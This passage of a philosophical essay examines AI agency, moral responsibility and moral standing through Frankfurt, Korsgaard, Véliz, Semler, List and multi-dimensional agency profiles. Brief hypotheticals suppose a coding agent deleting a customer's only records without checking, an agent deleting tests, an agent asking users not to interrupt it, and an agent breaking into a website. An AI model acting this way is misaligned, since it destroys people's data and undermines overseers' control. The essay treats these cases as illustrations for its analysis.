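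A robot with a flat battery can be recharged a year later, whereas a cell without energy usually falls apart. The difference isn't absolute, since some bacteria survive for years as dormant spores. Suppose engineers removed this difference by building a cleaning robot that continually manufactures its own parts and would disintegrate if it stopped doing so.

The 2009 definition makes a system an agent with respect to a particular kind of interaction with its surroundings. The new robot would therefore be an agent when it fetched power and repaired itself, but not when it cleaned, because clean floors do nothing to keep it going. If its owner then installed a meter that supplied electricity in proportion to the dirt removed, the cleaning would count as well. Yet the robot would detect dirt, return to missed spots and learn better routes exactly as before. The meter would give the robot a stake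 in cleaning, which may be a good reason to call the standard its own, but the robot would already have been cleaning the floor before the meter was installed.

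## Reflective evaluation, moral agency and responsibility

A cleaning robot whose continued operation depends on its meter has a stake in clean floors, but it can't evaluate whether it gives them too much weight. People can evaluate their own motives in this way. Many philosophers think this ability, called reflective evaluation, sets us apart, but they disagree about whether it makes us agents, persons, or appropriate targets of blame.

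### Wantons and persons

In his 1971 paper distinguishing persons from other agents, Frankfurt imagined two drug addicts. Suppose both want the drug, both also want to refrain, and both always give in. The first hates his addiction and wants his desire to refrain to be the one that moves him, which Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. The second, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may plan carefully how to get the drug, but he never considers which of his desires should move him.

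To have a second-order volition, someone must want a desire to move them to act, not just want to have it. Frankfurt describes a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel a craving for the drug so that he can understand them better. The doctor doesn't want to take the drug, so he wants the craving without wanting it to move him to act. A creature whose desires about desires were all like this would still be a wanton.

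Frankfurt counts very young children as wantons, along with all non-human animals that have desires. They still act, and a wanton may even reason very well about how to get what it wants. A chess program is similar in one respect, because it compares thousands of positions but never evaluates whether winning is worth wanting. A wanton can't have free will in Frankfurt's sense, which is the freedom to have the will one wants.

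Gary Watson asked in 1975 why a second-order volition, which is just another desire, should represent the addict any more than the craving does. The addict might be a wanton about that desire too, and a third-order desire would raise the same question. If developers gave the coding agent a component that scored its goals and suppressed any with a low score, the agent would have states about its own motives, but nothing in it would examine the scoring rule. Watson thought that the addict's judgement about what is worth doing represents him, and that such judgements differ in kind from desires.

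Charles Taylor drew a related distinction in 1977. A weak evaluator gives up one desire only because it conflicts with another, as when someone puts off lunch to swim before the pool closes. A strong evaluator ranks motives by their worth, and may refuse to act on spite because it is petty, even if acting on it would not conflict with her other desires. Someone who makes only weak evaluations can still decide what to do and do it, though Taylor thought such a person would lack a depth that we expect of people.

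A program that chose by adding everything into one score would look like a weak evaluator, because it would avoid spite only if spite lowered the score. Sarma used a similar point about single scores to deny that current language models are agents. On Taylor's account, that point would show at most that they are not persons.

### Does every action need a principle?

Christine Korsgaard holds that any action must come from the agent as a whole. If thirst simply pushes a woman's hand towards a glass, then on her view the thirst moved the hand and the woman did not. The woman acts as a whole when she follows a principle that governs her impulses, such as drinking when thirsty unless someone else needs the water more. By acting on principles, she makes herself a single agent instead of a collection of impulses, which Korsgaard calls self-constitution.

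Korsgaard thinks that other animals act too, even though they can't reflect on their impulses. An animal's instincts serve as its principles, because they settle what it will chase, eat or run from. People are aware of their impulses and have to decide whether to act on them, so she treats reflection as part of how humans act, not as a requirement for all action.

Korsgaard also hopes to derive morality from action. If acting means constituting oneself by principles, and nobody can avoid acting, then nobody can avoid the standards those principles must meet. She argues that these standards include Kant's requirement to act only on principles one could will as universal laws. Views that derive norms from what makes something an agent are called constitutivist.

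David Enoch objected in 2006 that someone could simply decline to be an agent in this sense. She could instead be a "shmagent", which is very like an agent but lacks the aim of constituting itself. If she is told that she isn't really acting, she can carry on with her "shmactions" without caring. Enoch compares this to chess. Perhaps nobody counts as playing chess without trying to win, but a person who moves the pieces only to make pretty patterns has done nothing wrong. The aim of chess gives her a reason to do something only if she already has a reason to play.

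Luca Ferrero replied in 2009 that nobody can opt out of agency the way they can quit a game of chess, because asking what reason there is to be an agent and weighing the answers is already exercising agency. Enoch answered that being unable to stop doing something doesn't give its standards any authority. A prisoner whose captors make him play chess forever may still have no reason to care about winning. Ferrero's reply seems to show that the shmagent can't argue her case without accepting some standards of reasoning, but this falls far short of establishing moral requirements, or even a duty to keep oneself unified as an agent.

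The reply depends on someone asking what reason they have to be an agent, so it can't be used against a chess program, which never asks. Enoch's objection applies more easily to artificial systems. A machine might plan, notice its mistakes and correct them, but have no interest in constituting itself. If we call it a shmagent, we will still want to know how it differs from an asteroid, and the answer will mention the planning and correcting. Under a demanding definition of "agent", that difference would remain, but we could no longer use the word to describe it.

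Rousse (2026), in *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, shows more clearly what reflection adds. A cat that hears a tin opener expects food, but it can't ask whether the sound is good evidence that food is coming. A person can ask this, and she can also commit herself to a claim, notice that it conflicts with another of her beliefs, withdraw it because it was mistaken, and explain herself to others. Rousse stresses that people mostly act out of habit, and reflect when something goes wrong or someone challenges them.

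A cat that trots into the kitchen has acted, but we don't hold it responsible as we would a person. Autonomy and personhood, as Frankfurt and Korsgaard understand them, require reflection. Whether something can act without reflection is a separate question from whether we can hold it responsible.

### Control and knowledge

*Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* traces back to Aristotle the idea that people are responsible only if they control their actions and are aware of what they are doing. It also points out that people who hand decisions over to learning machines lose some of that control and awareness.

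Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller (2021), in *First-person representations and responsible agency in AI*, spell out the two conditions. They understand control as responsiveness to reasons, meaning that the agent can detect what matters in a situation, such as that someone needs help, and can respond appropriately. This doesn't require deliberation, since a person who sees a child drowning and jumps in without stopping to think has responded to a reason. It also doesn't require that her choice have no prior causes, so control in this sense is compatible with determinism.

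The knowledge condition requires an agent to be aware of what she is doing, whether it is right or wrong, and what its consequences will be. If she does wrong, she must also be aware of at least one permissible alternative. She need only foresee the consequences that a reasonable person in her position would have foreseen, a test borrowed from the law of negligence. It is enough for her to know that her action puts people at significant risk, even if she doesn't foresee the exact harm. Suppose the prowler in Davidson's example, startled by the light, ran into the road and was killed. The man who flicked the switch would not be to blame, because no reasonable person would have foreseen the death.

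### The doctor who should have checked

Suppose a doctor prescribes penicillin without opening the patient's record, which lists a severe allergy to it. The patient dies that night, and the doctor never hears of it. She did not foresee or perceive the harm, and she believed she was helping. People would still blame her, because checking the record was her job and would have taken a minute.

Now suppose the hospital's computers are down, the patient is unconscious, and the doctor cannot wait. She prescribes the same drug, with the same result, and again never learns of it. Few people would blame her. She perceives none of the harm in either case, so the difference in blame must lie in what she could have found out.

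Philosophers call the first doctor's condition culpable ignorance, and they disagree about when ignorance is culpable. Michael Zimmerman holds that a person is to blame for acting in ignorance only if the ignorance traces back to an earlier wrong that she committed knowingly. On his view, the doctor is to blame if she thought "I really ought to check" and didn't bother, but she may not be if checking never crossed her mind. His view also implies that much of our everyday blame is mistaken. Others think the doctor is to blame if she could have checked, had good reason to, and didn't.

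Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller think that a theory must explain why we hold distracted drivers responsible for accidentally hurting people. They adopt Neil Levy's account of awareness, on which an agent is aware of something if she could easily bring it to mind and it is already guiding what she does. This works well for a driver who gets home safely while thinking about something else, but less well for one who hits a cyclist he never noticed, since he had no information about the cyclist to bring to mind. But he could have looked, and we seem to blame him for not doing so when he knew that careless driving puts people at risk.

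To be responsible for a harm, then, a person must have been able to foresee it or find out about it at the time, even if she didn't. When the computers were down, the doctor still had the general ability to check records, just as Ben could still swim while tied to his chair, but she couldn't use it. A general ability may be enough to make someone an agent without being enough to make her blameworthy.

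### When a machine should have checked

Suppose someone asks the coding agent to free disk space, and it deletes a large folder that holds the only copy of a customer's records. The agent could have listed the folder's contents first with one command. Suppose also that the hospital's scan-labelling program mislabels dozens of scans because they come from a new type of scanner.

The labelling program resembles the doctor whose computers were down, but its limitation is permanent because it has no means of finding out that its labels are wrong. The coding agent could have checked but didn't. Farina (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Systems, Responsibility and Agential Self-Awareness*, distinguishes agents that lack a relevant capacity from those that have it and don't exercise it, and thinks we are willing to hold the second kind at least partly responsible. "It didn't know" is therefore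 a better excuse for the labelling program than for the coding agent.

But an agent may be able to run the command without being able to see why it should. The doctor knew that patients can die of allergies and that this was a reason to check. If the coding agent lists a folder's contents only when its instructions tell it to, it has the means to check but isn't responsive to the reason for checking. An experimenter could test for this responsiveness by varying the folders and giving no instruction about whether to check. A responsive agent should check more often when the folder might matter to someone, and less often when it plainly holds temporary files.

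Passing this test would be some evidence of responsiveness to reasons, but not conclusive evidence, because what produces the behaviour also matters. *Meta Reflection, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* warns that it is very hard to identify mental states in AI systems, or to tell which mechanism produces an action and whether that mechanism is sensitive to reasons in the right way. Some philosophers think the machine could not be responsible even if we knew all this, and they give different accounts of what it lacks.

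### Pride, shame and moral zombies

In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, Himma accepts that something can be an agent without being a moral agent. Dogs act even though they can't deliberate about reasons, but a tree growing leaves is not acting. A moral agent must also choose freely and know right from wrong. That knowledge includes understanding concepts such as "wrong", grasping basic principles, recognising which facts make a principle relevant, and applying it correctly in clear cases.

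None of this mentions consciousness, but Himma thinks it is reasonable to hold that all of it presupposes consciousness, because praise and punishment make sense only as responses to beings that can feel such things as pride and shame. But a murderer who cannot feel shame is no less guilty. Locking up a computer to make it sorry would be absurd, but that shows only that one way of responding to a wrongdoer would be pointless.

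*Moral zombies* (Véliz, 2021) gives a deeper reason for requiring feeling. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an exact physical copy of a person that has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity, break promises and apologise as we do, but without feeling sympathy or guilt. Véliz thinks such a creature could not be a moral agent, and that algorithms resemble it in the tasks they take over from people. On this view, nothing could be an explicit ethical agent in Moor's sense without also being a full one.

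The argument draws on Hume, who held that beliefs alone don't move anyone to act morally. When we consider hurting someone, we imagine the injury and flinch, because we know what pain is like. Suppose a woman asks a moral zombie to get off her foot because it hurts, and the zombie does. Véliz doubts that it is responding to the woman's reason, since it has never felt pain. Its values could only be items on a list, each with a number for its importance, because "entities that do not feel cannot value".

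Véliz also argues that algorithms can't question their aims. Some for-profit colleges in the United States sell nearly worthless degrees and use algorithms to find poor and vulnerable people to advertise to. Such an algorithm can't decide that the work is wrong and quit. This is true of a program that ranks advertising targets, but less clearly true of a language-model agent, which may refuse to write such an advertisement and explain why, and may change its answer in response to a good argument. Véliz could reply that the agent still doesn't care about the victims. But that reply repeats the objection that the agent has no feelings, so its supposed inability to question its aims isn't a separate objection.

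Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, gives the fullest answer to both Himma and Véliz. Semler imagines a very sophisticated robot that has no experiences and asks whether it could act, possess moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand them.

For example, the robot would not know how pain feels, but it could know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do. We use much the same knowledge when we think about other people's pain, since we don't feel it either. Semler describes Aleks, who can take a short way home that would injure a bystander or a longer way that would hurt nobody. To respond to reasons, Aleks has to notice the injury, count it against the short way, and be ready to choose differently if the facts were different. Feelings often help people do this, but they can also get in the way, as when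 someone is afraid or has something to gain.

Understanding why an act is wrong involves more than following a rulebook. On the account Semler adopts, someone who understands this can follow an explanation, give one in her own words, and reach a conclusion about a similar case. None of these abilities obviously requires feelings.

Véliz and Semler also disagree about psychopaths, who can be highly intelligent but feel no remorse. Véliz takes them as evidence that intelligence without moral emotion doesn't produce a moral agent. Semler replies that psychopaths may just be bad moral agents, who understand morality but lack the motivation to follow it. Psychopaths' behaviour fits both descriptions, so we can't use it to tell which is right.

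The case of the foot comes closer to settling the dispute over moral agency. If the zombie steps off because it believes the woman is in pain and wants people not to be in pain, it acts for the reason she gave. To deny this, Véliz has to say that the zombie doesn't really want anything. Semler points out that many desires, such as a teacher's desire for a marker to write on the board, have no particular feeling. But the teacher wants the marker for the sake of something else, and one could hold that a chain of such desires must end in something the creature feels drawn to. The dispute therefore depends on what it is to care about something for its own sake, which neither side has settled.

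Véliz also has the practical worry that blaming algorithms would let the people who made them escape blame. Firms might well try to use algorithms this way. But one party's responsibility need not reduce another's, just as two people who plan a murder together can both be fully to blame for it.

### Companies as responsible agents

We already hold some things responsible that have no feelings of their own. In 1987, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but the law did not seem to hold anybody adequately responsible. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List uses this case to introduce responsibility gaps. A gap arises when an entity with only minimal agency causes a harm for which a human would have been responsible, and nobody else is fully responsible. An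 autonomous machine could leave such a gap even if its designers, owners, operators and regulators had all been careful.

A gap doesn't prove that there is something to fill it. A hurricane may cause terrible damage for which nobody is to blame, and we don't conclude that the hurricane is. According to List, an entity is fit to be held responsible if it meets three conditions:

- It can judge its choices to be right or wrong, and respond appropriately to those judgements.
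- It has the information needed to assess its choices, or reasonable access to it.
- It has the control needed to choose between its options.

The words "reasonable access" cover cases of culpable ignorance. Of the two doctors, only the one with a working computer had such access.

List argues that a well-organised company can meet all three conditions. It may have an ethics committee and a compliance department, and outsiders can challenge its decisions with moral arguments and get a reasoned answer. If an organisation can meet the conditions, they don't require flesh and blood, and a machine could in principle meet them too. List did not think the AI systems of the time met them. He proposed that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system is fit to be held responsible or a legal representative takes responsibility for it.

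One reply is that companies are made up of people, who can feel. When an ethics committee rejects a cruel policy, its members may do so because the policy horrifies them. List answers that what matters is whether the company as a whole responds to reasons, however it does so. That is a good answer to someone who thinks a responsible company would need a mind of its own that could feel. But it doesn't show that a system could respond to moral reasons if nothing in it felt anything, which is the case Véliz is concerned with, so the claim that machines could do this needs a separate argument.

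*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* objects to the proposed regulation, not to the three conditions. It argues that requiring machines to be moral is too demanding, given the technical difficulties and the other ways of checking their quality. We let hospitals use powerful drugs and X-ray machines without expecting the drugs or machines to be accountable for what they do. A regulator can require safety tests and compensation for victims without first deciding whether the machine is a moral agent.

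### Knowing that the act is one's own

Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller think that machines could meet most of the requirements for responsibility. A machine can represent the consequences of its actions and the alternatives to them. It can also have a function that classifies an action in its circumstances as "right" or "wrong", and can improve this function with feedback. The relevant kind of awareness does not require feelings, only that the information is available for reasoning and guides behaviour. The difficult requirement is that an agent be aware of its action as its own.

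They illustrate it with an invented test for COVID-19 that changes the colour of an infected person's nose. Marta takes the test, looks carefully in the mirror, and sees no change because of a trick of the light. She sets off for the cinema. A neighbour shouts, "Marta is going to the cinema with COVID-19." If Marta doesn't realise that the neighbour means her, she knows that Marta is doing something wrong without knowing that she herself is. She isn't responsible until she can think, "I am going to the cinema with COVID-19."

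The second example adapts a thought experiment by David Lewis. Two robots, R2D2 and C3PO, know every fact about their surroundings that a book could contain, including that R2D2 is beeping and C3PO is talking. It still seems possible that neither knows which of the two it is, and more facts of the same kind would not help.

What would help a machine have first-person thoughts depends on which theory of such thoughts is right, and philosophers disagree. Some explain them by consciousness. Sebastián has elsewhere explained them by self-maintenance, so that a system represents itself because doing so helps to keep it going. On that account, the condition that Barandiaran and colleagues placed on agency becomes a condition on responsibility. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller see no reason in principle why a machine could not meet it. They also accept that this reason for excluding machines disappears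 if, as some philosophers hold, first-person thoughts are not a special kind of thought.

A more modest solution may be to look at how an agent uses information about its own conduct. Suppose two copies of a coding agent share a project, and a log records that "Agent B deleted the tests". Agent B's instructions may include the name "Agent B", but the name is no use to it unless it connects the name with its own conduct. Now suppose that on reading the log, Agent B reliably stops deleting files and restores the tests, while Agent A carries on as before. Agent B is then using the information as information about itself. Requiring that it also feel like something to be Agent B would need a separate argument. Experiments on whether models can detect their own internal states concern a different ability, because a system could know which acts were its own without knowing anything about what was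 going on inside it.

Marta looked carefully, so her story also leaves out people who are to blame for not knowing what they are doing. If she had refused to look for fear of missing the film, we would blame her, though she would have been just as unaware that she was spreading a disease. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller note that many philosophers make an exception for such cases. With that exception, a person can be responsible for an act they were unaware of, but only if they could have become aware of it.

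Farina goes further and argues that awareness of one's own actions presupposes a self, at least in the minimal sense of experiencing things as one's own. In one example, Eva throws a cricket ball through a shop window without being aware that she is throwing it. If asked why she did it, she would say that she didn't. Farina concludes that Eva isn't morally responsible, though the law might hold her partly responsible. We usually associate this sense of ownership with a living body, so Farina considers whether machines might need one. She discusses an artificial stingray that Harvard scientists built from living tissue in 2016, which could swim and follow a light.

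People can lose the sense that an act is their own and still be to blame for it. In facilitated communication, helpers typed answers that they believed came from the disabled person they were helping. A helper who typed a false accusation of abuse would have no sense of having made it. But she could have tested who was writing by having someone ask a question that the disabled person could answer and she could not. If she had been warned of the danger and refused to run the test, not knowing that she was the writer would be a poor excuse.

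### Can a reward learner be to blame?

A different argument starts from how learning systems get their aims. In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada imagines an agent whose reward function gives it ten points for reaching cheese and none for grapes. The agent will always go for the cheese unless it makes a mistake or doesn't know what its actions lead to. It also can't learn to prefer grapes, because all its learning serves to get more of the reward. If the cheese is replaced with something evil, the agent can't knowingly and competently do good, and can't learn to want to. Sripada concludes that it isn't responsible for the evil it does.

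Sripada considers several solutions. Giving the agent a larger world to act in doesn't change its reward, and adding randomness only makes it less predictable. The agent could use a higher-order reward function to choose its reward function, but then someone has to fix the higher-order one in advance, which is a version of Watson's problem about second-order desires.

Another response compares aims with beliefs. People who start with very different opinions can come to agree if they see enough evidence, so perhaps agents that start with different rewards could come to share the right aims. Sripada objects that rewards are not analogous to opinions. Opinions change to meet a fixed standard, accuracy, whereas in reinforcement learning the reward is itself the standard, and the agent's behaviour changes to meet it.

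The argument could apply to people as well as machines. Sripada thinks it plausible that human beings are reinforcement learners too, in which case none of us is truly responsible for anything. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller, like Floridi, answer the objection that a machine's decisions really come from its designers by pointing out that the same doubt arises about people.

The agent's inability also may not excuse it. A man who cares only about money can't "competently" give it away, if being competent means getting what one cares about, but we don't usually excuse him for keeping it. Sripada would stress that the reinforcement learner can't change what it cares about, while the miser perhaps can. But Sripada also allows that learners become attached to new things. A child who enjoys being with his father and friends may grow to love the Detroit Lions football team for its own sake. If an agent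 starts out caring about enough different things, it might form similar attachments to people it once ignored, without any change in what it originally cared about.

The argument also assumes that a trained system pursues its reward. The imagined agent does, because it has learned exactly which actions bring the most reward. But, as with Sarma's argument, knowing how a language model was trained isn't enough to tell what it aims at. Sripada's conclusion therefore holds more clearly for an ideal learner than for the systems people build.

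### Can an agent that feels nothing be wronged?

Responsibility concerns what an agent owes to others, while moral standing concerns what others owe to it. One can exist without the other. A newborn baby has moral standing but is responsible for nothing, and a ferry company might be responsible for deaths without mattering for its own sake.

*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo et al., 2024) argues that AI companies should prepare for a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon matter morally. The basis could be consciousness or what the paper calls robust agency, which might be enough even without consciousness. The paper distinguishes several levels of robust agency. An intentional agent has beliefs, desires and intentions that together guide what it does. A reflective agent can also reflect on its own beliefs and desires, and endorse or reject them. A rational agent can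 assess whether they are justified.

Each of these levels requires more than monitoring outcomes, so a thermostat has no claim to standing on this basis. Frankfurt's wanton reaches the first level but not the second. If the first level were enough, and if a program that searches ahead has something like beliefs and desires, then we might already wrong some game-playing programs by switching them off, which is hard to believe. It is more plausible that reflective agency is enough. Babies and most animals don't reach this level, but that is no objection, because robust agency is supposed to be sufficient for standing, not necessary, and they have standing through what they feel.

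The argument that reflective evaluation is sufficient for moral status is broadly Kantian. A being that decides what is worth pursuing has ends of its own, and treating it as a mere tool ignores them. People who think only sentience counts reply that nothing can be good or bad for a being that never feels anything. Véliz remarks that we need not worry about algorithms regretting their decisions or harming themselves without realising it, because they can't suffer. Even List, who would hold some machines responsible, connects any stronger moral status with consciousness.

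One can object that people suffer wrongs they never feel. If a novelist's friend promises to publish her last book but burns it after her death, he has wronged her, though she will never know. But the novelist was once able to feel, and someone who thinks that only sentience counts can say that this is why his promise to her mattered. The example therefore shows that someone can be wronged without being hurt, but not that we can wrong a thing that has never been able to feel.

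David Chalmers imagines conscious beings who think and perceive but feel no pleasure or pain, and he thinks it would be wrong to kill them for our convenience. If he is right, the capacity for pleasure and pain isn't necessary for moral standing. But his beings are still conscious, so to test whether robust agency alone is enough, we have to imagine something that reflects on its aims with no experience at all. People who disagree about whether a moral zombie can value anything will probably disagree about this case too.

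Rousse suggests that experience may be a reason to take precautions on a system's behalf, while reflection may bring in the stronger demands that go with moral agency. If the coding agent made plans for months ahead, revised its own aims, and asked its users not to interrupt it, a defender of robust agency would think they owed it some reason for interrupting. Someone who thinks only sentience counts would first want evidence that the agent could feel anything.

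## Agency as a profile of several abilities

Dung (2024), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, argues that agency varies along several dimensions and that a system can be high on one and low on another. For example, the coding agent can plan many steps ahead but does nothing until someone gives it a task, while a bacterium acts without being given a task but plans nothing. Dung therefore doubts that the question of which system is more of an agent always has an answer. If so, a machine that never registers its effects may be less of an agent in one respect and still be an agent, a possibility missing from the exclusion argument.

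Dung describes five dimensions:

- Goal-directedness means aiming for certain states in many situations and trying to maintain them when something disturbs them.
- Autonomy means working without anyone's deliberate intervention. Animals start moving by themselves, whereas ChatGPT waits for a prompt. A system is more autonomous if it relies on what it has learned and less on what its designer built in.
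- Efficacy means affecting the world with nobody else as an intermediary.
- Planning means making decisions that depend on one another over time, guided by a learned sense of what will be useful later.
- Intentionality means acting for reasons. Having beliefs and being able to reflect on one's reasons is enough for this, and Dung leaves open whether less would do.

Evaluating outcomes is a higher level of goal-directedness. Programs that search ahead reach this level because they represent where their actions lead and how good each result would be. Psychologists can test animals for this ability. They teach an animal to press a lever for food, make the food unattractive (for example, by pairing it with illness), and then see whether the animal still presses the lever when no food follows.

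### Seven capacities

The computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton use a longer list. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper they updated in July 2026, describe seven capacities:

1. Representation: detecting and representing the surroundings, one's own state and the things one could do.
2. Goal-directedness: having goals or values, and spending resources such as energy on them.
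3. Expectation: estimating how valuable each available behaviour would be.
4. Decision-making: choosing and starting a behaviour, using those estimates or some other criterion.
5. Planning and self-monitoring: working out sequences of actions and carrying them out over time.
6. Learning: detecting whether an outcome matches what one expected, and revising one's expectations if it doesn't.
7. Autonomy: exercising the other six more or less without outside control.

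A sponge larva has a low agency profile. It has only the precursor of a nervous system and can't plan, but it swims towards light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place on a coral reef to anchor itself. A robot vacuum cleaner also has a low profile if it learns a map of the room by moving around it, starts up now and then to check for dust, and switches itself on or off accordingly. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that either is an agent, as long as we remember how limited they are. A grain of sand carried by a current may follow much the same path as the larva, but it doesn't use information or energy to get anywhere.

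Perceiving and evaluating one's own effects involves several of the seven abilities. Noticing how an act turned out belongs mainly to learning, and predicting how it will turn out belongs to expectation. An agent judges outcomes against its goals and acts on that judgement through decision-making. Reflective evaluation falls outside the seven, because Chai and Railton place self-reflection and self-regulation by norms among the further capacities of more sophisticated agents.

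Simple outcome monitoring has no clear place in this profile. A thermostat has no expectations to revise, but it detects whether the room has warmed up and keeps heating if it hasn't. Frankfurt's account of guidance relies on this kind of correction.

Feedback is only one of the seven items on Chai and Railton's list, but they give it a larger role than that suggests. They hold that a system solves its own problems, rather than having them solved by chance or by someone else, partly because it keeps adjusting when results differ from what it expected. They treat every action as also an experiment. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and its developers reported that it played better as they removed human input. If feedback matters this much, a system that gets none falls further short of agency than it would if all seven items counted equally.

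### Five systems compared

The table applies the seven capacities to five of the test cases. The classifier has finished learning. Programmers wrote the chess program's method of scoring positions, and the coding agent's parameters stay fixed while it works.

| Capacity | Thermostat | Bacterium | Diagnostic classifier | Chess program | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | Partial | Partial | Partial | Present | Present |
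| Goal-directedness | Partial | Present | Absent | Present | Present |
| Expectation | Absent | Absent | Absent | Present | Partial |
| Decision-making | Partial | Partial | Partial | Present | Present |
| Planning and self-monitoring | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partial | Present |
| Learning | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partial |
| Autonomy | Partial | Present | Partial | Partial | Partial |

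Many of these marks are open to dispute. The thermostat, the bacterium and the classifier register something outside themselves, but they don't represent the full range Chai and Railton describe. The chess program represents the whole board and every legal move. The coding agent's context includes the project's files, its own earlier steps and the tools it can use.

The thermostat gets only a partial mark for goal-directedness because it would keep switching on the heater even if the heater cooled the room. The bacterium uses its own energy to reach food. The classifier was trained to produce correct labels, but the finished program doesn't seek or maintain any state. Anyone who says it aims at the right label should probably also say that a calculator aims at the right sum.

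The classifier calculates probabilities about what the scan shows, but it doesn't predict what would happen if it gave a certain label. The bacterium apparently predicts nothing either, unless we count its chemistry as an implicit model. The coding agent often writes down what an edit should achieve, but it needn't estimate the value of the alternatives.

Almost anything counts as decision-making if "some other criterion" is enough. The thermostat compares the room with a set temperature, the bacterium reacts to a change in sugar, and the classifier picks the likeliest label. They get partial marks because none of them compares the outcomes its options would lead to. The chess program does this and works out long sequences of moves, but it doesn't track how well its plans turn out. The coding agent works through a plan, runs the tests and changes the plan when they fail.

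These marks describe what the finished systems do, so they exclude the classifier's training. They also exclude AlphaZero's games against itself, during which it would have been marked "present" for learning. On the bacterium, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) observe in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* that a single-celled organism's reactions seem to depend entirely on its kind and not on anything it has learned as an individual. The coding agent can adapt during a session, but without notes it loses what it has learned when the session ends. Chai and Railton mention newer methods that let a model keep training while in use, which could raise this mark.

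Only the bacterium is fully autonomous, because someone has to set the thermostat, supply the scans, start the chess game and give the coding agent its task. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* likewise attributes limited autonomy to classifiers, because they can run unaided once trained.

### Ranking the profiles

Under Dung's rule for comparing whole profiles, one system has more agency than another if it is at least equal on every dimension and higher on at least one. By this rule, the thermostat in the table has more agency than the classifier, because it is higher in goal-directedness and equal on every other dimension. The classifier's task is far more difficult, but that doesn't affect the ranking because difficulty is a matter of capability.

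The rule settles seven of the ten possible comparisons. The bacterium, the chess program and the coding agent all outrank the thermostat and the classifier, but none of these three outranks another. The bacterium is the most autonomous, the chess program is best at expectation, and the coding agent is best at planning and learning. The coding agent's mark for expectation is disputed, and if we changed it to "present", the coding agent would outrank the chess program.

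Adding up the marks would give a complete ranking, but the ranking would depend on an unstated choice about how much each capacity matters, and the idea of agency doesn't settle that choice. If "present" counts as 2 and "partial" as 1, the coding agent scores higher than the chess program, 11 to 10. If expectation counts three times as much as each of the other capacities, the chess program scores higher, 14 to 13.

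This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to rank agents, but less so for Dung, who wants to describe how systems differ. We can say that the chess program predicts its results but doesn't learn from them, and leave open whether it is more of an agent than a bacterium.

### Profiles for governing AI

Regulators need to know how much harm a system could do, and whether anyone could step in first. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, wrote with this in mind. They list four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, especially in combination:

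- underspecification, or how far the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to do so;
- directness of impact, or how far its actions affect the world without a human in between;
- goal-directedness;
- long-term planning.

Someone who compiles a literature review with a search engine has to type the queries, choose the papers and write the notes. A more agentic system would need only the topic. Chan and colleagues avoid a yes-or-no definition of agency. They use the word to counter the idea that developers fully control what their systems do, but insist that humans remain responsible for the harm these systems cause.

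*The AI Agent Index* (2025), a public database of agentic systems, uses the same four characteristics and shows why directness matters. Chatbots often cause harm through users who act on what they write, for instance by running malicious code, while an agent can directly break into a website.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, instead use autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Their efficacy score combines a system's degree of control with the kind of environment it works in. Control may be constrained, intermediate or comprehensive. The environment may be simulated, mediated (so that people have to carry out whatever the system proposes) or physical. If we number each scale from 1 to 3, their scores follow a simple rule:

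efficacy = control + environment − 1

A system that can only observe scores 0. AlphaGo, an earlier program that plays Go, scores 1, and a Waymo self-driving car scores 4.

Efficacy and generality mostly describe what a system can bring about and over how wide a range of tasks, so including them in a measure of agency counts capability towards it. This suits Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who want oversight to increase with risk. A driving program with intermediate control would score 2 in a simulator and 4 on a real road, where it could kill someone. But it might choose the same manoeuvres in the same way in both places, in which case moving it to the road would make its actions matter more without making it any more the source of them.

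Dung's efficacy dimension has a similar difficulty with people who have locked-in syndrome and can communicate only by moving their eyes. Dung says they are agents with high values on every other dimension, but that their agency is diminished because they lack efficacy. It seems more accurate to say that they can do much less than other people but are no less agents, just as Ben was no less an agent when someone tied him to a chair.

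Both governance profiles also omit whether a system can detect and respond to its own effects, which a regulator should want to know. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define efficacy as the ability to perceive and affect an environment, but their levels measure only the effects. Chan and colleagues' four characteristics don't include feedback. Suppose two programs can each shut down part of a power grid, but only one can detect that a hospital has lost electricity and reconnect it. Their profiles could be identical, although the one that can't is more dangerous.

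Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that empowerment might one day measure efficacy. This would create the opposite problem, because empowerment leaves out effects that a system can't detect, such as the hospital scan-labelling program's effects on patients.

### Where do agents begin?

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think that describing agency in degrees hides a difference in kind between having some agent-like qualities and being an agent. If we learn that a cat likes to push things off tables, we stop leaving mugs there. We rely on machines, but we don't trust them or expect them to understand why something is wrong. They therefore propose a threshold. An agent's actions and goals must always depend on what it has learned and achieved as an individual, on the range of things it can do, and on its surroundings, and must affect all three in turn. They concluded in 2024 that language models did not yet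 meet this threshold.

The cat example doesn't establish a sharp boundary, since we might also move a mug away from a robot vacuum that keeps bumping into the table. Few cats understand why breaking a mug is wrong, so whether a machine understands this can't be what separates agents from everything else.

Still, a profile needs a lower limit, or even a light switch with a motion sensor would count as an agent to a very slight degree. Dung holds that a system without even minimal goal-directedness is not an agent, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also require a goal. A robot that chose its movements at random might move and knock things over without help, but it wouldn't be an agent because it would have no goal. In the table, this limit excludes only the classifier.

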